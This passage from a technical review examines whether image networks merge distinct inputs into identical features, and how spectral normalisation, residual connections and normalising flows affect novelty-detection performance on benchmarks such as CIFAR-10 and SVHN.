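The dimension argument proves that merged pairs exist but doesn't show how to find them. Smith describes a way to construct them from the Jacobian J of the whole feature extractor. A small step t in the input changes the features by approximately Jt, so steps in the null space of J, where Jt = 0, leave the features almost unchanged. For the averaged features of the CIFAR-10 network, the null space has at least 3,072 − 640 = 2,432 dimensions. For the larger spatial map before averaging, it may contain only t = 0.

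A step of length ε in the null space still changes the features by an amount proportional to ε², so after n steps the total change is at most proportional to nε². For a path of fixed length C = nε, this bound is proportional to Cε, so halving the step length halves it.

Suppose the only feature is x₁² + x₂², and the search starts at (1, 0). At every point, the null direction is at right angles to the line from the origin. A step of length ε in that direction raises the feature by exactly ε², by Pythagoras' theorem. Going anticlockwise each time gives:

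| Number of steps | Length of each step | Final distance from the start | Change in the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The path follows the circle of points with the same feature value more and more closely, so the input moves almost as far while the feature hardly changes.

Smith requires only that no two steps have a negative inner product. This condition is too weak because it allows steps at right angles to one another, and n such steps of length ε end only √n × ε from the start. Reaching a distance D then takes D²/ε² steps, and the bound on the feature change is proportional to D² however short the steps are. The argument works only if the steps keep a common direction, as they do on the circle.

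They must also be very short. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far one can move from a photograph, in grey levels, before the Jacobian's prediction is off by more than 10%. One grey level is a typical change of 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For three networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the median distance in random directions was 0.12 to 0.16 grey levels. In ResNet-50, the null space covers at least 98.6% of the input dimensions, but moving about one grey level in a straight line along it changed the features of most images as much as moving in a random direction would. A search therefore has to recompute its direction many times to get far.

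### A cheaper search

Computing the full Jacobian and its null space at every step is too slow for a large network. The search that Smith ran instead tries to keep a single number constant, the distance between the current features and the original ones. Let g now stand for the gradient of that distance with respect to the image. The search draws a random direction v and removes the part of it that would change the distance:

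$$u=v-\frac{\langle v,g\rangle}{\langle g,g\rangle}\,g .$$

The search then moves a short way along u and repeats. The first step has to be a small random change, because the distance starts at zero and has no usable gradient there. The search draws v from only the low frequencies to make a coarse change, or from only the high frequencies to make a fine one.

Keeping the distance constant is easier than keeping the features constant, because the features can still move sideways around their starting point. Each straight sideways step ends slightly farther from that point, as in the circle example, so the distance gradually grows.

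Because each step uses a newly drawn v, successive steps in an image with 3,072 numbers are almost at right angles. A fixed number of equal steps therefore always covers about the same distance. The published image distances fit this pattern, averaging between 4.45 and 4.48 in every setting. For example, 2,000 steps of length 0.1 would give √2000 × 0.1 = 4.47. Under these conditions, the null-space argument does not guarantee a small change in the features.

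A distance of 4.47 corresponds to a typical change of 0.08 in each number of the image. That is about 21 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 5 if the network's inputs were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is common.

### Coarse changes move the features less

The theory predicts that a coarse change should be hard to hide from the network and a fine change easy. The search on CIFAR-10 produced the following feature distances, all at an image distance of about 4.47:

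| Coefficient | Any frequency | High frequencies | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| none | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

At every coefficient, coarse (low-frequency) changes moved the features about 30% less than fine (high-frequency) changes of the same size. The ratio of the low-frequency result to the high-frequency one stayed between 0.69 and 0.72, so the constraint did not alter the difference. Smith reports only that the predicted advantage of low frequencies did not appear, but these results show a consistent advantage for high frequencies.

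Spectral normalisation appears to help overall, since the low-frequency distance is 0.63 at a coefficient of 0.9 and 0.48 without normalisation. This comparison is less reliable than the one within each row, because different networks can have features on different scales. Doubling all of a network's features would double the distance without making any two images easier to tell apart. Judging whether 0.63 is small would require the typical feature distance between two ordinary images in the same network.

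The unrestricted search shows that the method is far from finding the best-hidden changes. At a coefficient of 0.9, it ended at a feature distance of 0.89, though it could have made the same coarse changes as the low-frequency search, which would have brought the distance down to 0.63. This is probably because the low band contains only 6% of the waves, so a random direction consists almost entirely of fine detail. The distances in the table are therefore upper limits on those a better search would find. The thesis has no comparison run without the projection, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the search and how much from the network's ordinary response to random changes.

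According to Smith, the prediction failed because feature maps lose their low-frequency dominance even when the change to the image is coarse. To test this, Smith inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block. In these networks, the search still found fine changes that barely altered the features, but it no longer found coarse ones. The filters restored the predicted pattern, but classification accuracy was no longer competitive.

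The filtered networks fit the theory even without the flawed step in its proof. If two images differ only at low frequencies and a filter follows every block, the difference entering each block also contains only low frequencies. The weaker bound, which doesn't assume dominance, then guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − L of the difference survives each block, the same fraction as in the original theorem. But over twelve blocks with L = 0.9, the guaranteed fraction is only 0.1¹², or one part in a trillion, so the bound can't explain the size of the effect. The networks respond poorly to fine changes because the filters directly remove most fine detail.

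The reversed result in ordinary networks could have a cause other than lost dominance, because the counterexample loses its coarse difference even though low frequencies dominate. Measuring dominance and the branch's output on the searched pairs would help to separate the two explanations.

### Equal confidence is not equal features

Other searches start from one photograph and head for a particular second one. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, call theirs Level Set Traversal. A level set is the set of all images to which a network assigns the same confidence in a given class. The algorithm takes a source image, such as a goose, and a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step it does the following:

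1. It computes the difference between the target and the current image.
2. It removes the part of this difference that would change the network's confidence in "goose", to a first approximation.
3. It moves 1% of the way along what remains and adds a tiny correction that raises the confidence again.
4. It stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source image.

Ignoring the removed part and the corrections, 400 steps that each cover 1% of the remaining distance leave about 2% of the original distance. After ten steps, 90% would remain, which explains why such a short run left the image visibly different from the target.

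The tests used about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (a vision transformer). They also included adversarially trained versions of both, which were trained on images altered to fool them. The table gives the typical pixel difference between the final image and the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average confidence in the source class.

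| Network | Pixel difference from target | Confidence at the source | Confidence on the straight path | Confidence in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the final image is only about two grey levels from the terrier, and people see a terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose. It also remains confident along the straight line between the two images. In the last column, which covers mixtures of the source and two final images, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is much more confident than the ordinary one, so training it to be insensitive to tiny changes also made it insensitive to much larger ones.

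These results concern confidence, and features can differ while confidence stays the same. In the sign(x₁) problem, suppose the extractor keeps both numbers and the output layer uses only x₁. The inputs (1, 0.3) and (1, 4) then receive identical confidence, but their features are 3.7 apart, and a distance-aware output layer could separate them. Level Set Traversal holds only one number constant, so the network's 2,048 averaged features can still vary a great deal. The paper's conclusion describes large changes that leave the network's activations unchanged, but the algorithm doesn't require the activations to stay the same. The paper's images show how badly a detector based on softmax confidence can fail, but not that the goose and the altered terrier have nearly identical features.

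*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, that also tries to hold a single output steady. It uses an image generator and an evolutionary search to move as far as possible from a reference image while preserving that output. In a test on 77 class outputs of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the response fell by 34% on average, so the match was only approximate. When the search maximised pixel distance, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. Maximising distance in the middle layers changed texture, and in late layers it changed pose. The pixel-distance result suggests that a class output can tolerate large coarse changes, though the rest of the network's features may still record them.

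### Images whose features do match

Model metamers address feature collapse more directly. A metamer is an image optimised until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a reference photograph. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues (2023) with more than a dozen image networks and 16 object classes. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people classified them at close to chance. Adversarial training helped most, although no network fully matched human perception.

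If the match is close, a distance-aware detector that used one of these deep layers would give such an image about the same familiarity score as the photograph it matches. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the frequency account, in which deep layers always preserve coarse structure. If they did, their metamers should contain the photograph's large shapes, and people could often recognise an object from those. However, the experiments did not measure which frequencies differed, and strong fine noise can hide a shape that is still present.

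Different networks merge different images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks remain unrecognisable, but finds that matching the activations of several networks makes them easier to recognise. Each network therefore ignores some image differences that the others detect and that the task does not require it to ignore. Comparing several networks might expose an image that one of them merges with a familiar photograph.

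The same kind of optimisation gives a different result in earlier layers. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) tried to recover 64 ImageNet photographs from their features by searching for an image with matching features. If many very different images had the same features, this search would often find the wrong one. In the early and middle layers of VGG19, it recovered the original closely, even when added noise reduced the correlation between the original and noisy features to 0.3. Results were similar in the early and middle layers of DINOv2 and the early layers of CLIP, two other image models.

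Their main measure of success was the correlation between the two images, which ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast, but other image measures gave the same trends. The results also held without the technique they used to discourage noisy reconstructions. Together with the metamers, this suggests that networks keep most visible detail well past their first layers and that severe merging happens later.

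### Which pairs matter for detection

A search can find pairs that chance would almost never produce. If all 640 averaged features of the CIFAR-10 network respond independently, the null space accounts for 79% of the dimensions around an image. A small random change then nearly always has between 18% and 24% of its squared length outside the null space, where the features can respond. A change that stays entirely within the null space has to be constructed. Images changed this way are a practical danger if someone can alter the input to get past a detector, such as a spam filter or an identity check.

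Without an adversary, the pairs that matter each contain a familiar image and a naturally occurring novel one. The contraction check included no such pairs, because both images in each pair came from the same dataset. Two CIFAR-10 photographs usually show different objects, which the network has learned to separate. A novel image may differ from familiar ones in ways that training never rewarded the network for preserving, and these differences need not resemble typical differences within the dataset or random changes.

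The check also tracks coarse differences through one block at a time, while the search measures the features of the whole network, so small losses in each block can add up. If each of twelve blocks kept 85% of a difference, every block could pass the contraction check, but only 14% would remain at the end. The ratio of feature distance to image distance in the low-frequency search at a coefficient of 0.9 is also 14%, although it depends on decimation, averaging and the scale of the features as well.

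Whether 14% is enough depends on how widely the familiar images are spread in the same features.

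## Novelty detectors with and without distance preservation

A novelty detector compares an image's features with the spread of features from familiar images, so its AUROC shows whether the differences that survive are large enough to use. If detectors work because the extractor preserves distances, removing only spectral normalisation should make them worse, but published results are mixed. In one comparison, spectral normalisation raises AUROC by up to 0.05, while in another the networks without it do best. Residual connections, the choice of novelty score and the training recipe often make a larger difference.

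### How three detectors score novelty

SNGP, the method of Liu and colleagues, places a Gaussian process on the features of a residual network with spectral normalisation. To keep the computation cheap, it approximates the kernel with a fixed set of random cosine waves, which turns the output layer into an ordinary linear layer with a measure of its own uncertainty. If the outputs for K classes are h₁ to h_K, the novelty score is

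$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_{k} e^{h_k(x)}}.$$

With two classes, an image that resembles the training data might have outputs of 4 and −4, which gives a score of 0.04. Far from the training data, both outputs return to about 0 and the score rises to 0.5. DUE, the deep kernel model introduced earlier, instead scores an image by the entropy of its predicted class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

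DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the usual softmax layer and adds the detector after training. It passes the training set through the finished network once and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features z of each class c, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The density at a new image's features is

$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

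where π_c is the share of training images in class c. A low density marks the image as novel.

Density can separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones when softmax can't. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. Softmax gives both classes a probability of 50% at (0, 0), which lies between them, and at (0, 8), which is far from both. The density is about 0.1 at the first point and about 10⁻¹⁵ at the second. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a set of handwritten digits that included deliberately ambiguous ones. When a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation had to flag pictures of clothing as novel, its AUROC was 0.83 with softmax entropy and 0.999 with density.

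That result also limits how much merging can have occurred among the tested images, because a picture of clothing with exactly the same features as a digit would have the same density, and the densities hardly overlap. Equal densities would not prove merging, though, since two points in entirely different parts of the feature space can have the same density. A low AUROC is therefore only weak evidence of collapse, even though a high one is evidence against it.

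### The same network with and without the constraint

Smith and colleagues measured novelty detection mainly to show that their modified networks were competitive. The networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had to flag as novel either house numbers from SVHN or small photographs of 100 other kinds of object from CIFAR-100.

| Coefficient | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
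| 0.9 | 0.935 ± 0.028 | 0.869 ± 0.008 | 94.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.917 ± 0.011 | 0.868 ± 0.006 | 94.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.933 ± 0.026 | 0.873 ± 0.006 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0.941 ± 0.007 | 0.897 ± 0.006 | 95.8% |
| 6 | 0.930 ± 0.025 | 0.892 ± 0.005 | 95.5% |
| 9 | 0.923 ± 0.022 | 0.897 ± 0.003 | 95.6% |
| none | 0.956 ± 0.016 | 0.902 ± 0.006 | 95.5% |

The unconstrained networks have the highest average AUROC on both SVHN and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, their lead over networks with a coefficient of 0.9 is 0.022, which is less than the error on the constrained result alone, so it could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the lead is 0.032, nearly four times the larger of the two errors. Only coefficients below 1 can guarantee that a residual block preserves distances, and these settings detected the CIFAR-100 images worst.

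They also lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point, so the tight limit may simply have produced poorer features. At a coefficient of 3, accuracy recovered and the gap on CIFAR-100 shrank to 0.004, within the error. For the networks trained on clothing images, with handwritten digits as the novel data, AUROC was instead slightly higher with the constraint, at 0.988 for a coefficient of 0.9 and 0.983 without normalisation, even though the constraint lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.6%. This AUROC difference is also about the size of the error.

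Mukhoti and colleagues ran a more precise comparison, with 25 training runs per setting. They trained the same Wide ResNet with and without spectral normalisation and computed softmax entropy and feature density. One of the novel sets, Tiny ImageNet, consists of ImageNet photographs reduced in size.

| Training data | Novel data | Entropy, no constraint | Entropy, constraint | Density, no constraint | Density, constraint |
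|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.906 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.781 | 0.831 |

The constraint improved the density score in four of the five rows and left the other unchanged. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.0% with or without it, so better classification can't explain the gains in the first three rows. SNGP also did better with the constraint in Liu and colleagues' ablation.

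Softmax entropy shows the largest gain in the table, 0.080, although it does not measure distance from the training data. Spectral normalisation must therefore affect detection other than by keeping novel features far from familiar ones. It may, for example, make the network less confident on unfamiliar images, or improve the features generally, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.3% to 81.0%.

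The strength of the constraint cannot fully explain why the two groups disagree. Smith and colleagues note that work of this kind usually sets the coefficient between 3 and 6, but their own networks were slightly worse at those settings than without the constraint. The choice of novelty score may matter more. Smith and colleagues do not name the score they used, and in the first row of the other group's results, the constraint lowers the result when the score is entropy and raises it when the score is density. The networks also differ. Smith and colleagues place batch normalisation between the residual blocks, where the constraint does not apply to it.

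Mukhoti and colleagues also changed the shortcut around each shrinking block. In a standard ResNet, this shortcut uses a strided convolution that depends only on the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch. They averaged the patch instead, so all four pixels affect the output. Averaging is a crude low-pass filter, so this change should help preserve coarse differences whether or not the network has spectral normalisation. They also replaced ReLU with a version that multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

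The test at ImageNet scale does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because each architecture appears in only one version. The novel images came from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ordinary classifiers mistake its images for known classes. Density reached an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50, 0.632 with a wider residual network and 0.517 with VGG-16, a plain stack of layers. Softmax entropy stayed between 0.504 and 0.507. Density clearly worked better with the residual networks, but even the best score is far from reliable detection.

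### Residual connections account for more of the effect

Spectral normalisation prevents merging only in combination with residual connections, and a study that adds both at once doesn't show which one helped. The experiment with two Gaussian blobs had this problem because it compared an extractor with neither feature to one with both. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, repeated it with a third extractor that had residual connections but no normalisation. Residual connections alone were enough to stop the plane from flattening onto a line. As they loosened the normalisation coefficient in the extractor with both features, it behaved more like the one with only residual connections.

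They then made the same three-way comparison on images, using DUE and a second detector, NatPN, which fits a flexible density model to the features and converts the density into an amount of evidence for each class. The unprotected version was a residual network with its residual connections removed. The fully constrained version had spectral normalisation on every convolution, linear layer and batch normalisation layer, with coefficients of 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. The full constraint sometimes improved detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but did not significantly improve it on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of tissue images. Charpentier and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in collapse to the residual connections.

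The constraint can also harm classification. Networks trained on grey digits and tested on coloured ones made more mistakes when the constraint forced them to represent colour. Colour helps a detector recognise that the images have changed, but it is irrelevant to identifying the digit, and the network would otherwise have learned to ignore it.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested a different protection, a decoder trained to reconstruct the image from the features. It did not prevent collapse in the toy experiment or improve detection on CIFAR-100. In their image networks, the decoder used the feature map before pooling, but the detector comes after pooling, so information used for reconstruction could still be lost before it reached the detector.

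Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the opposite case, normalisation without residual connections, using VGG-16. Across five pairs of training and novel data, adding normalisation changed the AUROC of the density score by between −0.003 and +0.004, which agrees with the theory. Without normalisation, the density score's AUROC on SVHN was 0.068 higher for the Wide ResNet than for VGG-16, nearly four times the 0.018 that the Wide ResNet gained from normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that normalisation made little difference and that residual connections may matter more, although in the main text they present the ablation as support for normalisation. As in the earlier comparison of VGG with a Wide ResNet, the two architectures also differ in depth, width and accuracy.

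In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (July 2026), Gillis and Spadon added the two ingredients one after the other. They trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used SVHN as distant novel data. They then froze the features and tested three detectors on them. Two were last-layer ensembles, which train 32 classifiers on the same features and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. The covariance version trains the classifiers to have uncorrelated activations, while the orthonormal version pushes their weights apart. The third detector, orthonormal certificates, finds 32 directions in which familiar features have values near zero and scores an image by how large its values are in those directions.

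| | Plain network | With normalisation | With normalisation and a residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance ensemble | 0.544 ± 0.033 | 0.576 ± 0.075 | 0.628 ± 0.039 |
| Orthonormal ensemble | 0.676 ± 0.035 | 0.641 ± 0.042 | 0.737 ± 0.020 |
| Orthonormal certificates | 0.305 ± 0.067 | 0.315 ± 0.049 | 0.202 ± 0.028 |
| Classification accuracy | 80.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |

Gillis and Spadon describe the architecture as fixed, but the last column adds a residual connection, so the rise from 0.544 to 0.628 reflects both normalisation and the residual connection. Normalisation alone raised the covariance ensemble's score by 0.032, well within the variation between runs, and lowered the orthonormal ensemble's score by 0.035. Both ensembles improved with the residual connection, but accuracy also rose, and the experiment did not include a network with only the residual connection.

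Separating the two ingredients requires all four combinations. The table shows which ones each comparison includes.

| Comparison | Neither | Normalisation only | Residual connections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, Wide ResNet | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, VGG-16 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Charpentier and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes |
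| Gillis and Spadon | yes | yes | no | yes |

No row of the table is complete, but together the comparisons give stronger support for residual connections than for spectral normalisation. Most of the networks that showed a benefit from residual connections had coefficients above 1 or no normalisation, so the lower bound on distances cannot be the reason. More likely, the shortcut passes the input forward by default, and ordinary training rarely produces a residual branch strong enough to cancel it.

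Better training data can matter more than either ingredient. Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet, then trained it with DUE to classify CIFAR-100. They averaged AUROC over five novel sets, but nearly every model perfectly detects one of them, a set of house numbers with incorrectly scaled pixel values. On the other four, the average was 0.771 with CIFAR-100 pretraining and 0.878 with ImageNet pretraining. AUROC rose from 0.756 to 0.973 on tissue images but fell from 0.746 to 0.722 on faces. Varied training data may lead a network to preserve differences that it would discard if trained only on the narrower task, but these include only some of the differences that matter for detecting novelty.

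### A bad score can hide good features

The certificates in the July 2026 experiment have an AUROC of 0.202, which is much worse than guessing. If the features of house numbers and photographs were identical, the score would be near 0.5. Instead, the detector separates the two groups fairly well but ranks them in the wrong order, and reversing the ranking would give 0.798. By that measure, adding normalisation and a residual connection increased the separation from 0.695 to 0.798, although the detector got worse. A user can't use this separation without knowing in advance that the ranking is backwards.

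Gillis and Spadon trace many of these failures to the length of the feature vectors. Suppose familiar features lie along the first axis and the detector uses the size of the second coordinate as its score. A familiar image with features (10, 0.5) scores 0.5, while a novel one with (0.3, 0.3) scores only 0.3. The novel image scores lower because its vector is short, even though that vector points 45° from the axis and the familiar one only about 3°. Dividing each score by the length of the vector gives 0.05 for the familiar image and 0.71 for the novel one, so the novel image now scores higher, as it should.

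They applied this correction to four trained networks without changing the features. The novel images classed as near are photographs of other objects, and those classed as far are house numbers, plus handwritten digits and textures for ResNet-18.

| Network | Near, original score | Near, direction only | Far, original score | Far, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.446 | 0.624 | 0.218 | 0.511 |
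| Wide ResNet, 10 layers | 0.529 | 0.689 | 0.794 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.605 | 0.778 | 0.677 | 0.872 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.922 |

For near novel images, the new score adds 0.16 to 0.18 in every network, more than three times the largest gain that Mukhoti and colleagues obtained for density by adding the constraint. The features already contained the information needed for this gain. Length can also be informative. In the second row, removing it turned a useful score for far images into a misleading one. On the same ResNet-18, trained without any constraint, a simple detector scales all feature vectors to the same length and then measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image. It reached 0.887 on near images and 0.934 on far ones.

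The training recipe can matter even more than spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.979 for DDU on SVHN across four architectures. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) obtained 0.663 with their own implementation. Their classifier was only 88.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% to 96.0% in the original work. They used a different optimiser and limited the features to 100 numbers. Either change could have affected detection, but the paper does not test them separately. The difference of about 0.3 between the two implementations is far larger than any effect of switching spectral normalisation on or off.

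Postels and colleagues were mainly interested in a different use of uncertainty, predicting when the classifier is wrong. They gradually degraded the images and measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from correct ones. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, at five strengths. In the other two tests, the network labels every pixel of a street scene. Cityscapes-C applies similar corruptions to photographs, and CARLA-C uses a driving simulator in which the sun sets or the rain gets heavier.

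| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

DDU does worst in every column, even though its network has the distance-preservation constraint. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only such method that consistently beats softmax entropy, but it does very slightly worse than softmax entropy on CARLA-C. They recommend against relying on feature density alone when the uncertainty has to predict errors.

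These results are not direct evidence of collapse, because a detector can correctly flag a change in the images and still be useless for predicting mistakes. An image taken at dusk may have unusual features but be easy to label, while an ambiguous image can have entirely familiar features and be misclassified. Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU with this in mind, using density to flag novel images and softmax entropy to judge the rest, but the test uses only density.

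The same group also varied the strength of the constraint and found no clear relation between it and the quality of the uncertainty estimates from SNGP and DDU. They ran this test on digits with a network of three fully connected layers, and they mention no residual connections. Without residual connections, stronger normalisation would probably not preserve distances, so the test is weak evidence about the constraint in residual networks.

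They chose each method's settings by the loss on held-out familiar images, which can remove a detector's protection against collapse. For the centroid method with the gradient penalty, the best penalty weight by this measure was zero, which left it with no such protection. Spectral normalisation also lengthens training, from 1.14 milliseconds per image with ordinary softmax to 2.26 with DDU.

### When tight class clusters help

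How far an image's features must be from those of familiar images to signal novelty depends on how spread out the familiar images are. Neural collapse shrinks that spread by drawing each class together, but it may also pull in novel images. The table shows two possible outcomes, using distance from the nearest class centre as the novelty score.

| Situation | Familiar images | Novel images | AUROC |
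|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clusters tighten | 0.4, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Clusters tighten, novel images stay outside | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.50, 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Clusters tighten, novel images move in too | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.50 |

In both outcomes, novel images end up closer to the class centre than before. Detection becomes perfect when their distance to the centre shrinks less than the spread of familiar images, and no better than guessing when it shrinks more. The amount of neural collapse alone therefore isn't enough to predict how well a detector will work.

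The mixed effects of distance preservation may arise partly because a lower bound on shrinking applies to every pair of images, including two familiar photographs of cats. The bound keeps a novel image away from the cats, but it also keeps the cats apart from one another, which widens their cluster. Wider clusters may do little harm when the novel images differ greatly from the training data, as the house numbers in SVHN do, but they may overlap with novel photographs of similar objects. The results of Smith and colleagues fit this explanation, since tight coefficients clearly hurt detection of CIFAR-100 images and had an uncertain effect on SVHN. But the loss of accuracy would explain the results equally well, and their tables do not include the spread of the clusters.

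Two ways of tightening clusters had opposite effects on novelty detection. L2 normalisation, which scales every feature vector to length 1, hastens neural collapse, and its proponents reported better detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, CenterLoss made detection worse. CenterLoss penalises all variation within a class, including variation that may distinguish novel images from familiar ones. L2 normalisation does not directly penalise this variation. Its benefit may not come from neural collapse, because removing length without retraining improved the detection of near novel images in all four of Gillis and Spadon's networks. Training networks with and without L2 normalisation and scoring both by direction would help separate these explanations.

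Making features insensitive to small changes does not produce the useful kind of tightening either. Gillis and Spadon compared an ordinary 28-layer Wide ResNet with three adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. With adversarial training, the covariance ensemble's AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.946 to between 0.893 and 0.919, and the certificates' AUROC fell from 0.839 to between 0.509 and 0.622. Accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to between 87.4% and 89.7%, so the lower AUROCs could reflect poorer features in general.

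A detector can also avoid collapse in the last layer by using an earlier one. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, two images with identical features at one layer have identical features at every later layer. An earlier layer therefore separates every pair of images that the last layer separates, and possibly others. Probabilistic skip connections, a method from 2025, fit a probability model to an earlier layer of a trained network, and layered intermediate predictions also use earlier layers. Complete neural collapse in the last layer does not necessarily harm such detectors.

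Using earlier layers does not guarantee better detection, because they also retain more of the variation between familiar images, such as differences in lighting and position. A novel image can be distinct from every familiar image in these layers and still lie within their overall spread. An older detector described by Mukhoti and colleagues combined Gaussian models from several layers and obtained competitive results. But it also altered the input images and used examples of novel data for tuning, so its results can't be attributed to the earlier layers alone.

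Reconciling the ablations would require measuring two distances at each layer, one from each novel image to the nearest familiar images and the other between familiar images of the same class. Their ratio would show whether the constraint, the residual connections or neural collapse makes novel images stand out more. Measuring both distances in all four combinations of normalisation and residual connections, with the same scoring methods and similar accuracy, would also show whether the features lose the information needed to detect novelty or the detector fails to use it.

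## Invertible networks: nothing is merged, yet novel images can look familiar

Exact feature collapse is impossible in an invertible network, because every image has its own features and running the network backwards recovers the image. Yet normalising flows, the best-known invertible models of images, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of photograph they were trained on.

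### How a flow scores an image

A normalising flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a code z of the same size. Training makes the codes of the training images resemble draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The change-of-variables formula then gives the probability density at any image:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

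The first term is the log density of the code under the bell curve. The second, the volume term, measures how much f expands the space around x. Suppose an image is a single number and f doubles it. The image 0.5 has the code 1, where the bell curve's height is 0.242. Because f spreads images over twice the length, the density at 0.5 is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484. A detector flags images whose log density, or log-likelihood, is low.

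RealNVP and Glow, two widely studied flows, consist of coupling layers. Each layer copies some of its input numbers, x₁, and changes the others, x₂, to (x₂ + t(x₁))·exp(s(x₁)), where a small network computes s and t. The change can be undone because x₁ is preserved, so the same network can recompute s and t from it. The layer's volume term is the sum of the values of s.

### House numbers score higher than familiar photographs

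In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one dataset and scored images from another. The table gives the average score in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Novel images |
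|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Images of a single colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern.

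*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs on SVHN of 0.055 for Glow and 0.060 for RealNVP, which means both rankings are almost completely backwards. However, Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.991 in the usual direction.

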